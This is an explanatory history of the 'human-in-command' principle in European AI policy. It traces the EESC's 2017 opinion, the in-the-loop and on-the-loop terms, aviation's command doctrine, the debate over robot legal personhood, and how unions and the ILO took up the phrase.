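# Origins of the human-in-command principle in European AI policy

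## The phrase, the institutions and the three powers

Human-in-command is the principle in European policy on artificial intelligence (AI) that people should decide whether, when and how to use an AI system, set its limits, oversee its overall effects and be able to override it. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC, hereafter the Committee), an advisory body of employers, workers and civil society organisations, brought the phrase into EU debate in 2017. Two years later, an expert group working for the European Commission defined it alongside two older terms, human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop.

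The phrase is easy to agree with, partly because it is so broad. Catelijne Muller, the Dutch member who steered the Committee's 2017 text, explained in the EESC press release *Artificial Intelligence* that she meant not only technical control but also people's choice of "if, when and how" AI enters everyday life. Her examples were whether we want AI to do certain jobs, provide care or take medical decisions, and whether we accept AI that may endanger safety, privacy or autonomy. Those are choices for a whole society, but the phrase also covers a hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic system and a nurse with a stop button. Control at one of these levels does not ensure control at another. A nurse may have a stop button even though nobody asked whether the hospital should buy the system, or may have no way to stop it even after a parliament has debated medical AI for a year.

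Command can be split into three powers. Deciding on use means choosing whether to put a system into service, for which tasks, and when to withdraw it. Setting limits means fixing in advance what the system may do and what it must leave to people. Overriding is the power to stop the system or reverse what it has done. One person may hold all three powers, but in most organisations different people hold them, and some people hold none.

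Any text that invokes the principle raises three questions: who holds the power (a legislature, an employer, the workers' representatives or a single operator), what they hold it over (AI in general, one system or one decision), and whether it is binding, so that somebody can enforce it against a company or authority that would rather not comply. The phrase "humans must stay in command" leaves all three open. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, partly settles the first by assigning duties to two roles, the provider and the deployer. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) borrows these two roles for its analysis.

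### Who can bind whom

The third question depends on how the EU works. The Rome Treaties of 1957 created the Committee to involve economic and social interest groups in building the common market. It assists the Commission, which proposes laws, and the Parliament and the Council of national governments, which adopt them. Those three are EU institutions in the legal sense, but the Committee is not. According to the European Parliament's *The European Economic and Social Committee* (2024), the Council appoints the members for renewable five-year terms on proposals from the member states. In practice, a third of the seats go to employers, a third to employees and a third to other groups such as farmers and consumers. The Committee had 350 seats in 2017 and has had 329 since the United Kingdom left the EU.

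According to the EESC, its bureau authorises work on an opinion and the three groups appoint a rapporteur, who drafts the text, usually with a study group of about a dozen members. One of six specialised sections then discusses the draft, and the full Committee votes on it by simple majority. Employers and trade unionists therefore both take part before the opinion is issued, which makes it some evidence of what organised interests will accept, although a simple majority does not guarantee that all three groups agreed.

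The EU institutions must consult the Committee before they act in some fields, including single-market law and employment policy, and may consult it in others. The Committee can also issue an opinion without being asked. The official record, the EESC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), lists its AI text as an own-initiative opinion adopted on 31 May 2017.

Article 304 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2016) requires every EESC opinion to be sent to the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Each opinion also appears in the EU's Official Journal. Under a 2014 cooperation agreement, the Parliament has undertaken to invite rapporteurs to present substantial opinions at its committees' hearings. The EESC's follow-up list gives a Commission department for each opinion. A recent own-initiative opinion on "pro-worker AI", for example, is listed with the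 department for employment.

An own-initiative opinion binds no one, and it can neither start nor delay a legislative procedure. Even an institution that has asked for the Committee's view may set a deadline of as little as one month and proceed without an answer once the deadline has passed. An own-initiative opinion also competes with many other texts for attention. The EESC's *Our work* gives an output of 160 to 190 opinions and reports a year, of which about a fifth, or some three dozen, are own-initiative.

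Article 288 of the same treaty (European Union, 2012) ranks the EU's legal acts by force. A regulation binds in its entirety and applies directly in every member state. A directive requires each member state it addresses to achieve a result but leaves the form and methods to national authorities. What a worker or a company can rely on therefore depends heavily on the national law that follows. A decision binds those it names. Recommendations and opinions "shall have no binding force".

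Expert guidelines do not appear on that list. The Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines and make recommendations on policy and investment (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). Shortly before the guidelines came out, Agence Europe's *"Prudent" guidelines on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* reported that they would propose no change to the legislative framework. In July 2020 the group turned the guidelines into a voluntary self-assessment checklist, which the European Commission describes as a tool for developers and deployers who want to put the requirements into practice.

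A Commission proposal for a law is closer to being binding, but it is not yet binding. Under the EU treaties, the Parliament and the Council must jointly adopt the act in the ordinary legislative procedure, and until they do, the proposal obliges nobody outside the process. Its wording still matters because it is the text that both institutions amend. The AI Act became a regulation through this procedure. A phrase can thus move from an opinion into guidelines and then into a proposal, becoming more prominent each time, before anyone has a legal duty to act on it.

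### In the loop and on the loop

Human-in-command is often confused with two narrower terms, human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop. Suppose a bank uses software to judge applications for consumer credit. With a human in the loop, the software assembles the file and recommends an answer, but the customer gets no decision until a loan officer approves or refuses the application. With a human on the loop, the software approves and refuses applications by itself, and would continue to do so if no officer came to work. Normally, an officer watches the decisions on a screen and can block one, reverse it or switch the software off.

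Baum and Laux build their definitions on this difference. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution, a role they call a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can intervene to prevent or change them, which makes the person a switch. An older ten-level scale of automation treats the move from one role to the other as just another increase in machine authority. At one level the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. For Baum and Laux, that step changes the kind of role the human has.

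The gate test concerns only a person's position. A mandatory signature counts as a gate even if it has become routine, so an officer who approves every file without reading it is still in the loop. Baum and Laux explicitly say that a person in the right position also needs the information, capacity and authority to use it.

EU usage is looser. The 2019 definition, reproduced on the web page *Human Agency and Oversight*, refers to the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle". A bank that gave its officers thirty seconds to block each loan could claim to meet that definition, but under the causal test those officers would be on the loop. Two companies can therefore use the same label for arrangements that work quite differently when staff are busy.

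It can also be hard to settle which decision the person is supposed to be in the loop of. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. If a bank relies heavily on a score it buys, its loan officer can approve or refuse the loan but has no part in producing the score, which may already have settled the outcome. Baum and Laux make the general point with a self-driving car. The driver may have to confirm each lane change and be free to overrule the route, but be unable to correct an emergency braking that is over before anyone can react.

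The driver might adjust the braking settings beforehand. Baum and Laux treat this as a separate form of being on the loop, which they call anticipatory. A person sets boundaries in advance, observes how the system behaves within them and revises them. In the bank, a credit manager might bar the software from lending above a certain sum or from refusing anyone because of their postcode. Setting boundaries requires the manager to judge whether the range of permitted decisions is narrow enough, whereas watching live decisions or auditing last week's means judging whether a given decision was acceptable. Baum and Laux expect anticipatory control to work better where systems act too fast and too often for people to react. It corresponds closely to the power of setting limits.

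None of this includes the power to decide whether to use a system at all. A loan officer, whether in the loop or on it, does not decide whether the bank should let software judge borrowers. Human-in-command adds that decision and brings in the bank's board, its staff representatives and perhaps a legislature to make it.

The loop vocabulary has an especially long history in the debate on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, sorted robotic weapons into those that select targets and use force only on a human command (in the loop), those that do so under an operator who can override them (on the loop) and those that need no human input (out of the loop). This division was already common. The US Air Force had written that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions, and Human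 Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that a 2012 Pentagon directive contained matching categories under other names. The campaigners counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to make a practical difference. Equipment then in service gave grounds for this concern. Operators of C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, had about half a second to overrule it, according to the military analyst Peter W. Singer, and few were willing to challenge its decisions.

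### Command in the cockpit

The vocabulary comes only partly from weapons. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also trace "human in the loop" to machine learning, where people's responses serve as training data, and to aviation, where the person is there to prevent unintended harm. Aviation also had a doctrine of command long before the Committee used the word "command".

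*Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) set out the principle for NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, after several accidents that stemmed from how crews and automated systems worked together. It argues that pilots must be in command because they bear the ultimate responsibility for the safety of a flight. To command effectively, they must be involved, which requires them to be informed. They must also be able to monitor the automation, so it must be predictable, since nobody can spot a fault in a machine without knowing how it normally behaves. Because people fail as well, the automation must also monitor the pilots, and each must have information about the other's intent. The air-safety magazine HindSight later restated the same argument for air traffic controllers.

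This defines command as a list of conditions that a designer can meet or miss, rather than as a title. Billings argued that the crew should have meaningful tasks throughout the flight, because pilots who are too far removed from the details cannot take over when the automation fails. One way to keep them engaged was "management by consent", in which the machine waits for the pilot's agreement, instead of "management by exception", in which it proceeds unless the pilot objects. This is the same distinction as the one between the gate and the switch, made thirty-five years earlier. Billings also recognized that nobody yet knew how to stop consent from becoming perfunctory.

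Billings's guidelines state that automation should have limited authority and must not become "insubordinate". His example was an engine controller that cut power to idle when it detected excessive speed, whether or not the other engines were running. The crew could not lock it out. Under the guidelines, designers also need compelling reasons to take away a pilot's ability to exceed the aircraft's normal operating limits. In one reported incident, the crew of a wide-body jet had to turn abruptly at 50 degrees of bank to avoid a collision.

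Of the three powers, Billings's pilot has a strong override and much of the power to set limits during the flight, because the pilot chooses how much to hand over to the autopilot. Billings urged designers to automate a function only for a good reason, but manufacturers and airlines mostly decide what automation is used, long before a given crew boards. Command here means one captain's authority over one flight, which is much narrower than the choice Muller had in mind. Neither Muller's explanation nor the Committee's official record of the opinion mentions Billings or the cockpit, so the doctrine counts as a precedent for human-in-command, but there is no evidence so far that it was a source.

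Billings was writing about two pilots and one aircraft. With newer AI systems, one person or a small team may oversee a fleet, meaning many agents working at the same time. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting through software tools. In the bank, it might collect an applicant's payslips, query the credit agency and write the reply without a person directing each step. Sometimes a coordinating program, which Mitchell and colleagues call an orchestrator, manages the fleet's tasks.

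## 2016 to 2017: the Committee's opinion and what it asked for

On 22 September 2016 the Committee decided to write an own-initiative opinion on how AI would affect the single market, production, consumption, employment and society. The rapporteur was Catelijne Muller, a former lawyer who sat in the Committee's Workers' Group. The section responsible for the single market approved her text on 4 May 2017. The full Committee adopted it on 31 May by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions, according to the EESC's *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), the Polish version of the adopted opinion. The opinion (file number INT/806) appeared in the Official Journal (C 288) on 31 August 2017.

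Only 176 of the 350 members voted, but 159 of them supported the text. No group had that many members, so the votes in favour came from at least two of the three groups. Only 17 voting members did not support it, so no group with a large turnout can have opposed it as a bloc.

On the day of the vote, Perlongo (2017), in *Livestream*, told readers of the robotics website Robohub to expect conflicting views among the members, especially on whether robots should have legal personality, meaning the capacity to hold rights and duties in their own name, as a company does. The debate changed little in the opinion. The section's draft from four weeks earlier, the EESC's Dutch-language *Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2017), already rejected legal personality for robots, and its passages on command match the adopted ones in substance.

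The Committee mostly had in mind AI systems that each did one kind of task, such as virtual assistants, self-driving cars, translation programs and automated financial trading. It complained that talk of superintelligence was crowding out debate about systems already in use, and it listed eleven areas of concern, from ethics and privacy to warfare. Human-in-command applies to several of these areas. The phrase appears four times in the opinion's nine pages, and its meaning varies.

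### Robots as legal persons

The Committee was arguing about a proposal from the European Parliament. Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the Socialists and Democrats group, had written a report on how civil law should deal with robots, and Parliament adopted an amended version on 16 February 2017. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* puts the vote at 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, but Parliament's own summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. Members rejected the report's idea of a universal basic income but kept its idea of robots as "electronic persons".

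In the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), members wanted to ensure that people harmed by robots could be compensated. They noted that existing law could not hold a robot itself liable. An injured person could claim against a manufacturer, operator, owner or user if the harm could be traced to one of them and that person could have foreseen and avoided it. Some of them might also be liable without fault. The EU's 1985 directive on defective products also allowed claims, but only for damage from manufacturing defects, and the injured person had to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Suppose a delivery robot keeps learning after its sale and knocks over a pedestrian. It may have left the factory without a defect, and neither its maker nor its owner may have been able to foresee what it would learn. Members feared that the ordinary rules would then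 fail to identify anyone who had to pay.

Parliament asked the Commission to study several remedies, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register linking each robot to its fund. The last on the list was to create, in the long run, a legal status for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Members stated in the same resolution that, for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) explained that the Commission did not have to act on any of these requests but had to give reasons if it refused.

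The Committee rejected every form of legal personality for robots and AI, mainly because it would weaken the incentive to prevent accidents. Manufacturers have that incentive when they must pay for accidents, but lose it if liability passes to the robot. In the English wording of a later position paper, EESC (2019), legal personality would "hollow out the preventive remedial effect of liability law". The Committee also warned of moral hazard among developers and users, who might take more risks if someone else bore the cost. It feared misuse of the legal form too, but gave no example. An obvious one would be a company that assigns its riskiest machines to electronic persons with hardly any money.

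The strength of the argument about incentives depends on who funds the robot and how. Parliament had left open whether contributions to a fund would be a one-off fee when a robot went on the market or periodic payments during its lifetime. If the manufacturer paid a one-off fee, an accident would cost it nothing more. Periodic payments that rose after accidents would restore much of the incentive, as premiums do in car insurance. The argument also applies to an option that involves no electronic persons. Parliament had suggested that manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who paid into a compensation fund might have limited liability, which would cap their losses in much the same way. The Committee did not discuss that option.

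The Committee did discuss the comparison between electronic persons and companies, which are legal persons whose shareholders normally risk only what they have invested. It rejected the comparison because a natural person is always ultimately responsible for a company. This is overstated, since a bankrupt company can leave its creditors unpaid, with nobody else obliged to pay them. A narrower argument is stronger, namely that people run companies and can fear dismissal, fines or prison, whereas an electronic person that made its own decisions would have nobody in that position.

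COMECE, the joint commission of the EU's Catholic bishops' conferences, objected on different grounds. It argued that responsibility presupposes a capacity for freedom and that freedom is more than autonomy. The Committee's objection was about how people would behave once they could pass on their liability, so it would stand even if someone built a robot that was free in the bishops' sense.

For cases like that of the injured pedestrian, the Committee asked only for a study of whether existing national and EU liability rules were adequate and, if not, which legal solutions would be desirable. Muller later called the idea of criminal liability for machines absurd because "there will always be a natural person to pursue", according to Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*. Parliament had questioned that assumption for civil claims.

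### "Machines remain machines"

This dispute helps to explain the wording of the Committee's main recommendation, point 1.6. It calls for a human-in-command approach with responsible, safe and useful development of AI, in which "machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times" (as the EESC position paper puts it in English). Three months earlier, the European Parliament had already considered it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". The Committee cited that resolution when discussing liability, so its drafters knew the text, but there is no evidence that they borrowed this sentence.

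Parliament demanded human control in the same resolution that suggested making robots "electronic persons", and its members evidently saw no contradiction. The two ideas can be compatible. A company, for example, is a legal person that its owners can control completely. So anyone who opposed legal personhood for robots had to say more than that humans must stay in control.

"Machines remain machines" can be read as a claim about legal status that does not limit how capable a machine may become. Parliament had reasoned that the more autonomous robots are, the less they count as simple tools in the hands of a manufacturer, owner or user, and it had raised the possibility of a new legal category for them. The Committee refused to take that step. On this reading, however much a machine learns or decides, it remains a thing that some people make and others use, and those people must answer for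 what it does.

The Committee never said this explicitly. It used the phrase twice, once in the general recommendation and once under the heading of superintelligence, and it dealt with legal personality elsewhere. The second use suggests a different worry, that machines might become masters. The two meanings are compatible, and because a dispute over robot personality was still going on the day of the vote, members almost certainly noticed the legal one.

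The wording on control is inconsistent. In point 1.6 of the Dutch draft, people "will retain" control, whereas in the Polish version of the adopted text they are "able to" retain it. A supervisor who could stop a machine but never looks at it satisfies only the second wording. The difference may be just a matter of translation, since the Dutch draft also uses the "able to" form when it repeats the recommendation in point 3.42. Even so, it suggests that nobody had thought hard about whether people must exercise control or only be able to.

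### The passages on command

Point 1.6 gives no test for telling which decisions people should keep for themselves. The Committee came closest to asking for one in point 3.12, which is in a part of the opinion about transparency. It observed that algorithms were playing a growing part in people's lives, for example in policing, mortgage applications and insurance, and that many systems were already hard for their users to understand, and increasingly for their makers too. It therefore wanted systems whose workings people can understand, check and explain afterwards. It added that someone must establish which decisions AI may and may not take, and when human intervention is desirable or required.

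Meeting the demand for transparency does not settle which decisions should be delegated to software. A bank might be able to explain every mortgage refusal its software issues, and its customers might still want a person to decide. Reserving the decision for a person is not enough either, because a loan officer who cannot find out why the software recommends a refusal has little basis for disagreeing. Billings had drawn the same link between information and command for pilots.

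The Committee did not begin the list that point 3.12 calls for. Parliament had at least given one example in its robotics resolution, which says that where robots assist in surgery, the planning of the treatment and the final decision to carry it out should "always remain with a human surgeon". The Committee's clearest refusal concerned war. It supported the call by Human Rights Watch and others for a ban on autonomous weapons, and it wanted the planned United Nations talks to cover AI in cyberwarfare too. However, point 3.39 also describes the ban as something to examine and consider seriously, which slightly weakens that support.

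In two other passages, command means workers' control over their own jobs. Point 3.25 is about "augmented intelligence", in which a person and a machine work together and each makes the other more effective. The Committee thought this the most interesting use of AI, but only if workers helped to develop the systems. Otherwise the systems might not be useful, and workers might lose autonomy, control, satisfaction and pleasure in their jobs. The Committee put "human-in-command" in brackets after "autonomy and control". It did the same in point 3.27, where it called for education in working with AI from an early age, including in ethics and privacy, so that people can keep autonomy and control at work.

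Those brackets are the closest the opinion comes to a definition, and they tie command to workers' control over their own jobs. The Committee was concerned that AI gave employers more ways to monitor staff, that algorithms already determined and allocated work without human involvement, and that people could lose important skills as their jobs became emptier. If software sets a warehouse worker's route, pace and breaks, the worker has lost autonomy even if every instruction is safe and the software never malfunctions.

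Points 3.41 and 3.42 cover superintelligence. The Committee cited the physicist Stephen Hawking's view that creating general AI, able to perform any intellectual task a human can, would mean the end of humanity, because AI would then develop faster than people could follow. Some experts therefore wanted a kill switch or reset button to deactivate or restart an out-of-control system. The Committee reported this proposal without adopting it, and instead repeated its general recommendation with small changes. It dropped the word "useful" and asked for responsibility and safety in deployment as well as development.

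Parliament had been more specific about overriding too. A model licence for designers, annexed to its resolution, called for "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)", and a code of conduct for engineers called reversibility a necessary condition of controllability. Users should be able to undo the last action, or a sequence of actions, and return to a good stage of the work. This goes beyond a kill switch, which can stop a delivery system but can't bring back parcels it has already sent to the wrong address. Parliament's code was voluntary, but engineers could have used it to design something, which is hard to say of points 3.41 and 3.42.

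### "If, when and how"

Muller gave command its broadest meaning in the EESC press release rather than in the opinion. There it covered "if, when and how" AI is used, including which tasks people transfer to it, how transparent it is and whether it is to be "an ethical player". The Dutch version of the release uses a plainer verb, *bepalen* (to determine). Command in this sense is a decision people can make before any machine is running.

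The opinion that 159 members voted for contains much of what the formula means, but not the formula itself. In point 3.12, the Committee asked which decisions people may leave to AI and when they should intervene. In point 3.24, it insisted that governments and the social partners (employers' organisations and trade unions) can determine how AI develops and how workplaces use it, and that they should make full use of that opportunity. It also wanted them to consider not only what AI can do, but which tasks people wish to keep doing themselves.

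In the press release, Muller grouped these points under the label human-in-command. The opinion does not use that label in 3.12 or 3.24, and where the Committee did apply it to something concrete, it meant a worker's autonomy and control. The press release therefore shifted the emphasis from the workplace towards society. It also made the idea easier to reuse, because "if, when and how" lists decisions to be made, unlike "machines remain machines". The expert group's 2019 definition again included a choice about use.

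### Two holders of command

The opinion thus puts two parties in command. Society, acting through governments, the social partners and civil society organisations, chooses what to delegate to AI, while the worker at the machine should keep autonomy and control. The opinion divides the three powers very unevenly between the two.

| Power | Society | The worker at the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding on use | Chooses which decisions AI may take (3.12) and how workplaces use AI (3.24); may seek to ban a use, such as autonomous weapons (3.39) | No individual say; trade unions take part as social partners (3.24) |
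| Setting limits | Sets safety requirements that systems must meet before use (3.8), an ethical code (1.7) and standards (1.8) | Helps to develop the system (3.25) |
| Overriding | Watches for disruptive developments and responds with policy or law (5.3) | Keeps "autonomy and control" (3.25, 3.27), with no stated right to stop or overrule the system |

The worker's share is much weaker. Helping to develop a system gives people a voice in its design but no veto over its purchase, and it does nothing for staff whose employer buys a finished product from abroad. The Committee's standard in point 3.25 is "sufficient" control, but the opinion does not specify whether this means a right to reject the software's instructions or merely a choice of the order in which to carry them out.

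Society's command can also conflict with the individual worker's. A government, employers and unions might agree after long debate that software should allocate hospital shifts, because it spreads night work more fairly. Society would then have exercised its command in full, but a nurse who used to arrange shifts with colleagues would have less control than before. Conversely, a law that let every worker refuse a system would take the choice away from everyone else who had agreed to it. The Committee did not say which should take priority.

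The organisations that use AI hardly appear in the opinion, although they make many of the decisions in practice. A hospital, bank or warehouse company chooses a system, configures it and tells staff how to use it. In the opinion, businesses help to set safety requirements, and employers' organisations negotiate with unions and governments. Point 3.21 adds that managers and professionals should take part in the changes so that they stay in charge of them and do not become their victims. But no passage on command requires the organisation using AI to justify its choice, name a responsible person or withdraw a system that works badly. The AI Act later filled this gap with its category of deployer.

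### What the Committee left open

In the key sentence of point 3.12, the Committee demanded that someone settle which decisions AI may take, but it did not say who or by when. It was more specific about participants elsewhere. It wanted policymakers, AI and safety specialists, businesses and civil society organisations to set safety requirements together, and a longer list of groups, including consumers, schools, care institutions and academics in fields from law to philosophy, to monitor developments. The Committee offered to shape, centralise and stimulate the wider debate itself, which could inform a decision but had no rule for reaching one.

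The Committee also did not say what should happen while the debate goes on. The firmest rule in the opinion, point 3.8, is that people may put AI systems into use only if they meet specific requirements for internal and external safety. Internal safety means, for example, that a system is reliable and resists hacking. External safety means that it behaves safely in society, including in unfamiliar or critical situations. Mortgage software could meet both requirements and still make a decision that people would rather keep for themselves, and the bank could use it unless that decision was on a list reserved for humans. Four years later there was still no such list, and in its opinion on the proposed AI Act the EESC invoked its "long advocated" approach to ask that the law reserve certain decisions for humans.

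The proposed means of enforcement also favoured safety over the power to decide on use. The Committee wanted standards for verifying and checking AI systems, and it suggested exploring European certification and labels. It also called for a review of existing law in the six areas where Parliament's technology assessment panel had found 39 EU legal and policy texts that might need changes. Muller compared the standards she wanted with those for food and household appliances. Such standards are much better suited to making products safe than to deciding whether they should be used. Rules on toasters, for example, set how safe a toaster must be but let the buyer decide whether to own one.

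The EESC also wrote that five American companies (Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft) held most of AI development, including the platforms, data and expertise. It wanted a European infrastructure of open-source learning environments, realistic test sites and high-quality data, partly so that others could build AI and partly for competitive advantage. More European suppliers would give a hospital or a government a wider choice of systems, but no way to make a supplier change a system, and the public would still have no say when a company decided to add AI to a product that millions already used.

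Muller left the choices about jobs, care and medicine to "us", but the people that word covers may disagree. A hospital board may see shorter waiting lists, while a nurse sees less time with patients and a patient sees a machine that nobody asked about. The Committee expected governments and the social partners to act jointly, but provided no way to settle disagreements between them. Because it attached no outcome to the principle, both sides of such a dispute can invoke it. That happened inside the Committee in January 2025, when it adopted an opinion on "pro-worker AI" which, according to the EESC, called for rules to close gaps in workers' protection and keep humans in control. Employers answered with a counter-opinion, EESC (2025), in which they recalled that AI "must always follow the human in command principle".

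## 2017 to early 2019: how the phrase spread before the guidelines

The Committee's opinion was not binding, so in the twenty months after the vote the phrase "human-in-command" spread only as far as other bodies chose to repeat it. Some cited the Committee, while others used the same or similar words without naming a source. In those cases, the order of the dates does little to show that the wording came from the Committee, since a drafter could have picked it up from a colleague or at a conference.

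### A demand for collective agreements

UNI Global Union, an international federation of service-sector unions, borrowed the most openly from the Committee. The web page for its *10 Principles for Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2017) is dated "11.02.17". This almost certainly means 2 November, in American order, because 11 February would be nearly three months before the Committee's section approved its draft. The fourth principle, on human-in-command, follows the Committee's formula almost clause by clause. The Spanish version, *Principales 10 principios relativos a la Inteligencia Artificial Ética*, lists among its sources an EESC page for an opinion from the single-market section, which had prepared the AI text.

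UNI made small but important changes to the Committee's sentence, in which machines remain machines and people retain control over them. In UNI's version, machines keep the legal status of tools, and legal persons keep control of them and responsibility for them at all times. The first change makes "machines remain machines" a statement about law, at least for UNI. UNI's ninth principle supports this reading, because it rules out giving robots legal responsibility and follows a British set of robotics principles in assigning that responsibility to a person.

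Replacing "people" with "legal persons" makes the sentence less helpful to workers. A hotel chain is a legal person, so if it buys software that schedules its receptionists and keeps full control of that software, it satisfies the sentence even though the receptionists have no control over the software. UNI was presumably thinking of liability, where there must be someone to sue.

Workers' protection comes from the rights UNI attached to the principles. UNI said workers should be able to access, manage and control the data that AI systems generate, and to get an explanation when an employer uses AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal. Employers should consult them on developing and introducing such systems. Workers should also be able to appeal against an algorithm's decision and have a human review it. The Committee had given the individual worker no stated right to overrule a system. The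 right of appeal comes closer to one, but someone else decides the appeal, and only after the algorithm has made its decision. UNI also suggested building a check called "8798" into AI systems to reflect the core labour conventions. The name apparently refers to Conventions 87 and 98, on union rights and collective bargaining. If the check failed, the system would have to shut down.

UNI also had a way to make its principles binding. In the English wording reproduced in OECD's *Top 10 Principles for Ethical AI*, they are "concrete demands" for unions to write into collective agreements and global framework agreements. An employer can be held to a collective agreement it signs, but not to an own-initiative opinion. UNI acknowledged that only a few company agreements anywhere contained such rights.

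Other unions also took up the phrase. industriAll Europe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy brief from the European federation of industrial unions, called for the "primacy of humans" over machines and referred to this approach as human-in-command. It credited both an October 2017 resolution of the European Trade Union Confederation and the Committee's 2018 opinion on AI and jobs. The resolution came five months after the Committee's first AI opinion, but industriAll did not trace the resolution to that opinion.

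### "Final decisions affecting work"

The phrase reached its widest audience through the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions set labour standards. Its Global Commission on the Future of Work began meeting in October 2017, eventually under Stefan Löfven, the Swedish prime minister, and Cyril Ramaphosa, the South African president. According to Job Market Monitor (2019), the commission's report, *Work for a brighter future*, was released on 22 January 2019. *Work for a brighter future* (ILO, 2019) asks for a human-in-command approach "that ensures that the final decisions affecting work are taken by human beings", and later adds "not algorithms".

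The Committee had demanded control over machines at all times, but the ILO's commission demanded it only for final decisions about work, which is easier to check. A delivery company fails if its software dismisses couriers automatically and passes if a manager must approve each dismissal. In Baum and Laux's terms, the ILO's version puts a gate at the end of the process. It does not cover the choice to let software rate couriers, although the commission's members separately wanted workers and managers to negotiate the design of work, and surveillance and management by algorithm to be regulated.

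Giving a human the final decision may achieve little, for a reason IndustriAll explained in the same month. A manager who rejects the software's recommendation and turns out to be wrong will be blamed, but one who follows a bad recommendation will not. Managers therefore learn to follow the recommendations, and in practice the software makes almost all the decisions. IndustriAll was reasoning about incentives and gave no measurements, but such a workplace would fully meet the ILO's wording, since a human being takes every final decision.

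The sentence in the report requires only "human beings", which includes managers, so it also matters which humans are in command. De Stefano (2018), in *Negotiating the algorithm*, a working paper for the ILO by a labour lawyer at Leuven, pointed out that an employment contract already gives the employer authority over the worker, and that limiting this authority is a vital function of labour law. Keeping a human in charge of the software may simply preserve managers' authority and give them better tools for surveillance. De Stefano therefore wanted unions and other collective bodies to help govern such systems, and treated their participation as the way to secure human-in-command. Ramaphosa's explanation, quoted by VOA, also points towards the workers, saying that the approach should ensure that technology "frees workers and improves work rather than reducing their control".

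The ILO report's notes and bibliography give no source for the phrase. De Stefano's paper shows that it already appeared in an ILO publication in 2018. Philip Jennings, who was UNI's general secretary when it published its principles, also sat on the Global Commission. He is a plausible link, but no document shows that he supplied the wording. The press soon merged the versions. Down To Earth's *Humans should always be in control of AI and Robots* explained the ILO's phrase as meaning that "machines remain machines", which is the Committee's definition.

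### What the Commission took up

The European Commission was slower to use the phrase. On 9 March 2018, three commissioners announced the expert group on AI. According to the announcement carried by WiredGov, the group would advise on building a "European AI Alliance" of interested organisations, support the coming AI strategy and draft ethics guidelines by the end of the year. In drafting the guidelines, it was to consider fairness, safety, transparency, the future of work and democracy, and to consult widely.

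Muller welcomed the plan, saying that it fully took on board what the Committee had requested nine months before, according to EU Reporter's *#EESC backs Commissioner Ansip's outline of forthcoming #ArtificialIntelligence strategy*. The article lists four requests: a European ethical code, a European AI infrastructure, a check on whether existing laws were adequate, and more innovation, especially for the common good. Human-in-command is not among them. Her claim has some basis for the ethical code, since the Committee had asked for one and the expert group was now to write guidelines. But the European Parliament had also asked for an ethical framework, so this overlap doesn't show whose request the Commission was answering.

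The European Commission published its strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, on 25 April 2018. In the main text, the Commission mentions only that the Committee had issued an opinion on the topic, and it cites that opinion in a footnote next to Parliament's robotics resolution. The phrase human-in-command does not appear, so the Commission did not adopt the opinion's main recommendation, at least in those words. In June, Muller nevertheless told Agence Europe that the Commission had taken her suggestions into account "almost 100%".

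The Commission made only scattered remarks about human control. It said that developers should build AI systems so that people can understand the basis of the systems' actions, and that policymakers should consider when consumers dealing with an automated system should be told how to reach a human, and how to ensure that someone can check or correct its decisions. It also recalled the right in EU data protection law not to be subject to purely automated decisions, a right that has exceptions. These remarks concern the people affected by a decision. They would help a customer whom a bank's software has refused a loan, but they do not give the loan officer any particular role.

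The Commission had largely decided in favour of using AI. It wrote that AI "is not just imposed on society" and that governments should steer the process in dialogue with the social partners and civil society, which is close to the Committee's point 3.24. However, this steering was mainly meant to spread the benefits and prepare people for the change. In the same strategy, the Commission wanted the "vast majority" of European companies to adopt AI and aimed for at least €20 billion of public and private investment by the end of 2020. The Committee also wanted a strong European AI industry, so the two bodies were not in open conflict. But Muller's formula began with "if", which left open the choice not to use AI, and the strategy offered little support to a company considering that choice.

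Another footnote lists UNI's principles among the texts from which the coming guidelines could take inspiration. The Committee's idea thus reached the Commission by two documented routes, directly through the opinion and indirectly through the unions. The footnotes show that officials knew of both texts, but not that anyone had yet decided to use the phrase.

### The rival phrase

The phrase "meaningful human control" started from a better position than "human-in-command". The Commission wanted the guidelines to build on the work of its advisory body on ethics, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which had completed a statement on AI on the day of the March announcement. The *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) took the phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons and cited Article 36, a campaigning organisation. The phrase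 meant that humans, "and not computers and their algorithms", should ultimately remain in control and so be morally responsible.

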